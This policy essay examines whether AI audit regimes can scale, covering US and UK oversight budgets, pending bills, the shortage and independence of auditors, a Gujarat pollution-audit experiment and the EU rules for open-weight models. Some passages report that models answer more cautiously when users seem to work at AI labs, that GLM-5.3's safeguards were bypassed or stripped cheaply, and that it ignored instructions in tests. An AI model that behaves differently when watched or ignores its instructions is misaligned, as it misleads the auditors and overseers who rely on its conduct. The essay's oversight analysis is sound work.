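The AI industry could easily afford any of these sums, but they are large compared with what governments spend on examining AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is at most £660,000 per technical employee, and the money also pays for policy and operations staff. Full audits of twenty developers, at 5 person-years each, would occupy roughly the whole technical staff for a year and leave nobody for the institute's research.

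The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. Its budget is $11.0 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), and the administration has asked for $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, puts the current budget at $15 million. Either current figure would just about cover the six-developer example if the center did nothing else, and the requested budget would fall slightly short of the cost for twenty developers.

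Congress has several proposals for the center, with very different amounts of money attached.

| Bill | Yearly sum for the responsible office | Fees from developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | No fee provision |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Up to the center's full costs |
| FRONTIER Act | None stated | Registration costs only |

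The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) authorises $100 million, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, up to that amount. It would have to cover licensing IVOs and reviewing their reports, along with many other duties, such as work on international standards and tools to detect AI-generated content. The Cato Institute judges that $100 million would comfortably cover the center's forecast costs. This may well be right at first, since private IVOs would do the audits. But the sum is the same in all three years, so if the number of developers doubled, funding per developer would halve unless fees made up the difference.

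The House Science Committee advanced a more modest bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would authorise $20 million a year, give the center no regulatory powers, and let it hire up to 15 technical experts under special rules that allow higher pay. If each developer took 5 person-years to audit, 15 experts working only on audits could cover three developers a year.

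The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as the successor to the Great American AI Act, would give the oversight work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong commentary, points out that the new bill dropped the earlier bill's $100 million, special hiring authority and most of the power to charge fees. The office would still have to write rules for developers' safety frameworks and for IVO licensing within 180 days. Congress may fill these gaps before any vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

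A larger budget has some support in the administration. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". But in November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials were moving to the White House. An office in this condition would struggle to supervise auditors for six developers, let alone twenty.

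### Whether high training costs keep the problem small

The growing cost of oversight would matter little if the number of developers stayed low. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, predicts that the pool of models will be small because reaching dangerous capabilities takes a very large investment. The largest training investment in 2017 was $600,000. The most capable models of 2024 cost over $100 million, and the proposal projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Few companies can spend that much, so a regulator could examine each model closely.

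The proposal needs a small pool of models because its process is demanding. It borrows from how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. Afterwards, the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use. A regulator could hardly do this for hundreds of models without a very large staff.

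The argument still describes the leading companies well, since hardly anyone can match Anthropic's spending on compute. It has been less accurate about the number of models, because a handful of rich companies can release a great many, and each would need its own certificate under an approval scheme.

The more serious problem is the access effect, in which falling costs let more developers reach a given capability. *Certified Safe* draws on the rising cost of the largest training runs, but matching an older model gets less expensive each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold a year, and at that rate a model that cost $100 million to train in 2024 would cost under $3 million to match in 2026. This assumes that everyone has the best methods, which overstates what newcomers can do, but many companies could afford even a cost several times higher. High training costs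 therefore keep the number of developers to oversee small only while the dangerous capabilities are also the newest ones.

As training gets cheaper, audits also become more expensive relative to the model. An audit programme of $1.5 million adds 1.5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $3 million one. A small company might need only 2 person-years of auditing, but at the rate assumed above that would cost $600,000, or about a fifth of the cost of a $3 million training run. In 2024, it was reasonable to treat the cost of oversight as trivial compared with the cost of the model, but it isn't for developers that reach the same capability later and more cheaply.

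### If developers pay for their own audits

Perhaps the strongest argument against worrying about cost is that the public doesn't have to pay it. If each developer pays for its own audit, audit funding grows automatically with the number of developers. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both allow this. The companies now in scope can easily afford it. A $1.5 million audit is 0.3% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and even a $5 million level 3 audit would be 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a single quarter.

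For large developers, this mostly resolves the concern about money. It covers A, R and M, the terms in the formula that are multiplied by n. It doesn't produce more trained auditors, and it gives auditors a reason to please their clients, but those are problems of staffing and independence rather than money.

The remaining parts, S, D and V, are harder to fund this way. A good test suite benefits every developer, so each would prefer someone else to pay for it. A developer that is hiding won't pay for a search to find it. If developers paid the auditors' supervisor directly, the supervisor could come to depend on them much as the auditors do.

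A compulsory levy would solve much of this, because the government would collect the money and decide how to spend it. Illinois already makes large frontier developers share the state's administrative costs. The Great American AI Act would let the center charge IVOs and large developers up to the full cost of its work and spend the proceeds without waiting for Congress. A levy like that could fund most public costs even as they grow with the number of developers. This is a good objection to the claim that money must run short, but it depends on legislators adopting the levy.

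The FRONTIER Act would lose most of this advantage. Its fees could pay only for running the register of large developers, not for licensing IVOs, reading their reports or searching for unregistered companies. Developers would also have up to a year to register and start paying, while the rules would be due within 180 days. The office's most demanding work would therefore depend on whatever money Congress or the Commerce Department provided.

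Payment by developers also becomes harder to defend at the higher assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues specify that at level 3, the auditor's payment must come from a source other than the company being audited. A levy could meet this condition if a public body chose the auditor and paid the bill. But then the money for the most expensive audits would pass through a public budget, which would have to grow with the number of developers.

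Small developers would also find audits harder to afford, because some of the costs don't fall with the size of the company. Auditors still have to learn how its systems work and test its model for the same dangerous capabilities as a larger developer's. At a fixed price of $1.5 million, an audit would take 3% of annual revenue from a company that makes $50 million and 30% from one that makes $5 million. Some companies would stop training their own models and rent one instead, or sell themselves to a larger rival. That would leave fewer developers to oversee, but it would also protect the largest companies from competition.

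Legislators have mostly dealt with this by leaving small developers out. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. It would require regular assessment by an IVO only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, says tying the rules to spending spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. At the lower spending threshold, an average of $333 million a year, a $1.5 million audit would add less than half a percent to the developer's costs.

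This protects small companies from the cost, but it relies on the same assumption as *Certified Safe*, that dangerous models are expensive to make. A company that developed a dangerous capability for $50 million would not need an audit. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when reviewing the thresholds, but it allows the office only to raise them. If training became cheap enough for small developers to build models that warranted oversight, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those developers.

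## The supply of qualified auditors

The third premise of the argument about numbers is that money and qualified staff do not rise as fast as the number of developers. Money may be the smaller problem. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, the combined $2 billion would be $400 million a year, enough to pay over 1,300 people at the $300,000 per person-year assumed above. But Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations doing safety assessments of frontier AI probably had only a few hundred full-time employees on the work. Even if a large part of the $2 billion goes on computing power and software, the two companies could run out of people to hire before they spend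 it all.

### Who can do the work now

The estimate draws on public staff figures. The UK's AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff, is much larger than the non-profits. METR, which tests frontier models, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which mainly studies deceptive behaviour by models, had 15 to 20. The newer AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which designs standards for audits, is also small. In January it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The $13 million works out at about $464,000 per employee per year, so $300,000 may be too low. At that rate, $400 million would pay for about 860 people, which is probably still more than the whole field employs.

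Firms that check other companies' computer security are another source of auditors. They could immediately take on the part of an audit that covers ordinary company security, because methods for testing it are mature. Brundage and colleagues consider the AI-specific part, such as protecting model weights, far less developed. One of these firms, Schellman, already sells accredited AI assurance. Its chief executive, Desai (2026), asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. As an accredited firm, Schellman has an obvious interest in the answer.

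A large accounting firm could qualify as an auditor under the Illinois law by hiring experts in frontier safety, if it could find them. The law's test is therefore looser than Bramwell (2026) suggests in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, which says the law describes a profession that does not exist.

Twenty developers would need only about 100 auditors on the earlier estimate, and the pool contains a few hundred people, but many of them work for governments and many do research rather than audits. Developers also tend to want the same few organisations. METR works inside Anthropic and was also one of the four assessors that OpenAI signed on 16 November, along with Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose well but gave the assessors less than the employee-level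 access that its chief executive had promised in September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. Teams of that size at twenty developers would require 120 people, more than twice METR's entire staff at the start of the year.

### The skills an audit team needs

Brundage and colleagues say auditors need at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Auditors also have to know how tests go wrong. In August, the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be, and answer more cautiously when the user appears to work at an AI lab. The effect was small on average, but it could make a model look safer to an auditor than to a customer.

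Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would hold auditors to a much higher standard. Interviewed by Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. He also thinks that auditors need to talk to employees above all, because getting a million documents helps them no more than getting none.

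If Chiodo is right, the total number of auditors matters less than the number in the scarcest role. Suppose every audit needs one specialist in each role. The number of audits the field can complete in a year is then

K = the smallest value of s_j × a_j across all roles j

where s_j is the number of available specialists in role j and a_j is the number of audits each can join in a year. If only eight people who have run very large training jobs are willing to be auditors, and each can do two audits a year, the field can complete 16 audits. Hiring another hundred experts in governance would not raise that number.

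The claim that auditors must be able to train a model seems too strong for a compliance audit like the one in Illinois. An auditor without that skill can still confirm that a safety team reported its test results to the board. The claim is more plausible for deeper audits, because someone who has never managed a large training run may not notice what is missing from its logs. Most people with that experience got it at a frontier developer, which limits the supply of auditors and makes them less independent.

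### The recruitment problem

Several people who want more auditing have started to warn about staffing. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, Irwin (2026) reports that too few people have the skills for a regime like the one proposed in Massachusetts, which would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question the companies. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about internal governance. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called continuing audits "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem insurmountable with a concerted effort.

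Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are working on a bill that would deal with the shortage by having government do some of the work at first, while private IVOs built up their capacity. They have not released a text, so it is unclear how long this transition would last or how much government would take on.

The plan would allow a law to take effect before the private auditors were ready, but government would be hiring from the same small pool, usually at lower pay. The UK's institute shows that a government can recruit enough technical staff if it spends the money, so the plan probably depends on Congress giving the federal AI testing center several times its current budget.

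### Why a small pool threatens independence

Many of the people best qualified to audit a developer have worked for one or may want to. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the critic Joe Bak-Coleman traces the links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets shared standards for evaluators. He finds that staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and that some of the charities' wealthy donors also invest in AI companies. AVERI has received donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, and its founder, Miles Brundage, was OpenAI's policy chief.

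The forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in a follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, that this question misses recent jobs and pending offers. One METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic while assessing the company. Another left OpenAI, joined METR, and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, though Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

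None of this proves that an assessment was biased, and Bak-Coleman says his point concerns the structure rather than anyone's intentions. The structure matters more because outsiders often can't check the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

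Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would help, but they would also shrink the pool of auditors. The journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. If an audit standard barred people from auditing a developer for that long after leaving it, instead of only requiring disclosure, it would exclude nearly everyone who had helped that developer build a recent model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions while someone else leads the audit.

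Many experts also hold shares in AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. Former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell their shares at short notice.

Auditors who work inside a company for months can also become less independent. Chiodo describes them joining the staff for Friday drinks and finding it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". A larger pool of auditors would make it easier to rotate them before this happens.

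### Too few clients

Other professions commonly treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15% and eleven to keep each below 10%. Six companies signed the White House accord, so a firm that audited all six and had no other clients would get 16.7% of its fees from each.

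If m audit firms share n developers evenly, each client provides m/n of its auditor's fee income. The table shows this share alongside the staff needed at 5 person-years per developer.

| Developers | Share from each client, one audit firm | Share from each client, two firms | Share from each client, three firms | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 50% | 30 |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 15% | 100 |
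| 100 | 1% | 2% | 3% | 500 |

As the number of developers grows, this conflict of interest becomes easier to solve, but the shortage of auditors gets worse. With six developers, there are probably enough auditors, but losing one client could ruin a firm. With a hundred, a firm could risk losing a client, but the work would take more people than the field is likely to have. With around twenty, two or three firms could roughly meet the limits if they could find 100 qualified people.

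Firms with other income can meet the limits on fees from a single client sooner. A $1.5 million audit falls below 10% of fees once a firm earns more than $15 million. Accenture earns far more than that, but an organisation with AVERI's planned budget of $6.5 million a year would get 23% of its money from one such client. Other income can also create conflicts of interest. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, so a critical audit put both at risk. Accenture's main business includes helping companies deploy AI, which gives it a stake in the industry's success.

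Charitable funding reduces evaluators' dependence on fees, but they still need a developer's permission to examine its next model. Brundage and colleagues think frontier AI may need a higher limit than 10% or 15%, at least while there are so few clients. A higher limit would be realistic, but it would allow a degree of dependence that other professions regard as a warning sign.

### Whether rapid growth lowers quality

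In the earlier illustration of falling training costs, the number of actors able to afford a given capability rose from five to 30 in two years. The number of auditors would have to grow about 2.4-fold each year to keep pace. Even if nobody left, 59% of auditors at the end of each year would have less than a year's experience, and each experienced auditor would have about 1.4 newcomers to train. Actual growth seems slower. The AI Evaluator Forum grew from eight founding members in December 2025 to twelve members in November 2026, a rise of 50%, and some of the new members may have been doing this work before they joined.

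There have been so few AI audits that there is little direct evidence of how growth affects them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) draw a warning from the boom in environmental, social and governance (ESG) investing, where auditors often work to standards so broad that their certificates risk approving whatever a company already does. Raji and colleagues also blame limited capacity for failures in government testing. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology did not measure whether facial recognition worked equally well across demographic groups, and started only after an outside audit exposed the problem.

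A legal requirement can create demand for audits without making them useful. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). The problem was the law's design more than growth. Growth probably does the most damage when the work arrives before anyone has agreed what a good audit looks like, and frontier AI is close to that point. Anthropic noted in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

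Legislators can avoid poor audits by excusing developers that can't find an auditor, but then fewer developers are audited. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach, requiring signatories to get independent external evaluations at least when they can find qualified assessors. Europe's rules for medical devices were stricter, and a shortage of certifiers followed.

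Brundage and colleagues recommend regular public reports on how much audit capacity exists and how good it is. One measure would be whether two auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. This would be a good test of newcomers, but each comparison takes up the time of two auditors, and auditors are scarce.

### The Gujarat experiment

Better incentives might raise the quality of audits without adding many people. The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as a developer will in Illinois. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

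Researchers divided factories at random between the existing system and a reformed one. They randomly assigned an auditor to each factory in the reformed group instead of letting the factory choose. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, and independent technical staff revisited some factories to repeat the measurements. Later in the experiment, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

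Under the existing system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit even where the true level was higher. Auditors in the reformed group gave far fewer false passes. The factories they audited also polluted less, presumably because managers could no longer count on a favourable report. Because the reforms were introduced together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

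The central pool would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A levy on developers could fund it, and a developer could no longer punish an auditor by withholding the fee. Random assignment is harder because it needs several qualified auditors without conflicts of interest. If three firms were qualified to audit a developer and one had recently hired the developer's former staff, only two would be left to draw from.

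Repeat checks are also less powerful where each auditor does few audits. If an auditor writes f false reports and the regulator re-checks a share q of all reports at random, the chance of re-checking at least one false report is

1 − (1 − q)^f

If one report in ten were re-checked and re-checks always revealed falsehoods, an auditor who falsified twenty factory reports would have an 88% chance of being caught. An auditor who softened reports on two AI developers would have a 19% chance. Re-checking half of all reports would raise that chance to 75%, but it would also increase the total staff needed by half if each re-check took as long as the original audit.

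The comparison is weakest on measurement. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same limit, but an AI auditor may have to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and two honest experts could disagree. Models also change between visits. A regulator could still re-run tests on a saved copy of the model and check whether the auditor's evidence supported the conclusion. These checks would catch invented results more reliably than lenient judgements.

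### Proposals to enlarge the pool

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system close to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign auditors to audits. The proposal's main weakness is that the fee scheme would be opt-in, so a developer expecting a bad report could stay out. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, convening the founding members. Anthropic seems open to pooled funding. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying Accenture directly but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Steady funding could also let new audit firms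 train people before they win any contracts.

Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide broad coverage at the lower assurance levels by drawing on more sources of talent, but could not immediately meet demand at the highest levels. They propose an accreditation programme with a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work under an accredited auditor, which would help to train them. The programme would need an agreed syllabus, examiners who know the subject, and a body that could withdraw accreditation after bad work. Overly strict requirements at first would reduce the number of available auditors.

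Universities may be the quickest source of new auditors. Many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have much of the technical skill, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that extra training and pay could bring them into audits. They would need secure access to confidential material and enough time away from their own research. They would also need rules on future employment, since a student who hopes to work for a developer has the same conflict of interest as an auditor with a pending job offer.

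Subcontracting would make better use of existing specialists. An accounting firm could lead an audit and bring in a biosecurity expert for three weeks, who could then move on to another audit. This lets each specialist join more audits, but it does not create more specialists. The lead auditor would have to take responsibility for the whole audit, or firms could blame each other for mistakes. An independent firm might also lend its name to work done mostly by a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings personally might discourage this, and the practice has improved results in financial auditing.

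Legal protection could bring in firms that would otherwise refuse to audit the most dangerous systems. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue for many times the audit fee. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor" for auditors who act in good faith, follow accepted practice and handle confidential information properly. Legislators would have to write it narrowly. If it also covered careless work, people harmed by a model that an auditor had wrongly approved might be unable to recover anything from the auditor or the developer.

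## Developers who release model weights

When auditors find a fault in a closed model, the developer can fix it on its own computers for every customer at once. A developer that has released its weights can't fix the copies other people have downloaded, which they can run and change themselves. Open-weight release is therefore the hardest case for scaling oversight, because anyone who substantially modifies the model becomes a developer too, and no plausible supply of auditors could examine them all.

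How many of these people need an audit depends on what they do with the weights. Only a few organisations train large open-weight models from scratch, because it costs so much. Many more people modify those models, usually by fine-tuning them on new data. Others only run a model that somebody else made, so they aren't developers.

### What an auditor could examine

| What the organisation does | Before release | After release |
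|---|---|---|
| Trains a large model | Training records, security, tests without safeguards, the decision to release | The public weights, and preparations for the next model |
| Modifies a model | The new training data and the behaviour of the modified version | The modified weights, if the modifier published them |
| Only runs a model | Nothing, as it releases no model | Access controls, usage logs and the tools connected to the model |

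An audit of an organisation that trains large models and releases their weights looks much like an audit of a closed developer, except that it has to finish before the release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model, through its own services in late October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). That left about eleven days in which Moonshot could still have changed the model in response to an outsider's warning. Even a level 1 audit, the shallowest that Brundage and colleagues describe, takes at least a few weeks.

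Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Outsiders can test the released version, but to check how much Moonshot reduced this ability, an auditor would also need the earlier version, which only the company can provide.

People who modify models are much harder to audit. Many have no safety staff to interview and keep few records. An auditor could compare a modified model with the original, but someone would have to find the modified one first. Auditing a company that only runs a model is mostly an ordinary check of its computer systems, which existing security firms can do.

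### What the developer gives up

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3* describes two early cases that show why a release is hard to undo. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca for under $600. They took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it remained available. Meta had not meant to give LLaMA to everyone, but a leak can have much the same effect as a deliberate release.

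The developer also loses control of the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip them from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Attackers may not need to spend even that, because Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but the non-profit SaferAI found something similar in the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, according to The Next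 Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

When someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards, a developer that has released the weights can't update the filters on downloaded copies or suspend the people using them, as a closed developer could. An auditor should therefore give little weight to an open-weight model's safeguards and assess what the model can do without them, ideally also after some cheap fine-tuning. The findings should stay valid for longer than those about a closed model because the published weights don't change, but they can still go out of date as people build better tools around the model.

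Developers who release model weights also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek had no account to suspend and no record of the attack, so even a deep audit of the company would not have identified the attacker.

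The committee also warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. This makes it very hard to estimate how many developers modify released models. A count of the models on a public repository such as Hugging Face, a website where people share models, would miss those that companies adapt for their own staff and do not upload, and it might include ten copies of one model that an enthusiast uploaded in different file formats. The total could therefore be far above or far below the number of developers, and it would not show how many versions are dangerous.

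### Testing without permission

Releasing a model's weights makes one part of an audit much easier, because anyone with enough computing power can test the model for as long as they like without the developer's consent. In the six weeks from 17 September 2026, at least four organisations published assessments of GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the first to assess GLM-5.3, and called it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. Anthropic's assessment followed twelve days later. In October, Epoch AI compared the model with closed ones and then tested it on the Firefox browser, whose programmers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The security firm Irregular tested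 the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

Few closed models get this much independent scrutiny. Open weights also let other researchers repeat the work on exactly the same model, whereas readers of METR's report on Anthropic couldn't check the redacted evidence. Auditors depend less on their clients too, since a developer can't punish a critical tester by withdrawing access. In the earlier cost formula, reviewing a release becomes more like a shared cost, because one careful test can serve every regulator in the world.

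But these assessments all appeared after the weights were public, so they could warn banks and software companies but couldn't stop the release. They also examined the same model for the same danger, and a less famous model might get no attention. An auditor can't learn about Zhipu's security or internal decisions from the weights, and still needs the company's cooperation to examine those.

Testing the largest models also takes hardware with a lot of memory. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters. These take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and even compressed to half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Universities and small non-profits may have to rent the hardware, though this is probably still much cheaper than negotiating access and sending a team into a company.

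### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases trailed by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1), so open models have stayed fairly close since 2024 without clearly catching up.

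Other measures give longer lags, especially for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the gap on the institute's own tests has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
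|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The estimated lag depends on the test. An earlier forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The difference may arise because developers tune their models to questions they can see. All of these estimates also leave out the stronger models that closed developers have not released.

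Even so, every lag is within the one-year cut-off that Brundage and colleagues use, so Moonshot, Zhipu and Amazon count as frontier developers, though none signed the White House accord. A lag of three to seven months is also shorter than the year between audits in Illinois. A dangerous ability could appear in a closed model just after its developer's audit, and anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability before the next audit.

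Restricting closed models seems more useful than Uren (2026) suggests in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argues from this kind of progress that there is little point in doing so. In the spring, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Zhipu had a model with comparable abilities about five months later, but the defenders had made good use of that time.

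Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, and American companies use them widely. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes this use to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier, and says that much of it is hard to track. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, for work such as customer assistance and programming. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reported that new releases surged in 2025 but that users settled on only a few of them. An audit programme that covered the most popular base models could therefore reach a large share of the use, even if it missed most of the developers.

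### When a modifier becomes a provider in EU law

The EU has tried to avoid regulating everyone who modifies a model. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission defines as one that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Charging for commercial use ends the exemption. The House Homeland Security Committee says that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which might also disqualify a model.

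Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so the developers of the most capable open-weight models probably have the same duties as developers of closed models. If the Commission restricted such a model's access to the European market, it could do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only in exceptional cases. European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the test, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute:

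C_mod > C_orig / 3

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains that if the original model's compute is unknown, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. A modifier who qualifies as a provider has duties only for the modification.

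The one-third compute test applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 with extensive further post-training, so on this reading the two are one model. If another company had done the same training with more than a third of K3's compute, it would have become the provider of a new model.

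Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification reaches a threshold, which keeps the number of providers small enough to oversee. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The rule makes sense for general capability, since a little fine-tuning rarely turns a weak model into a strong one.

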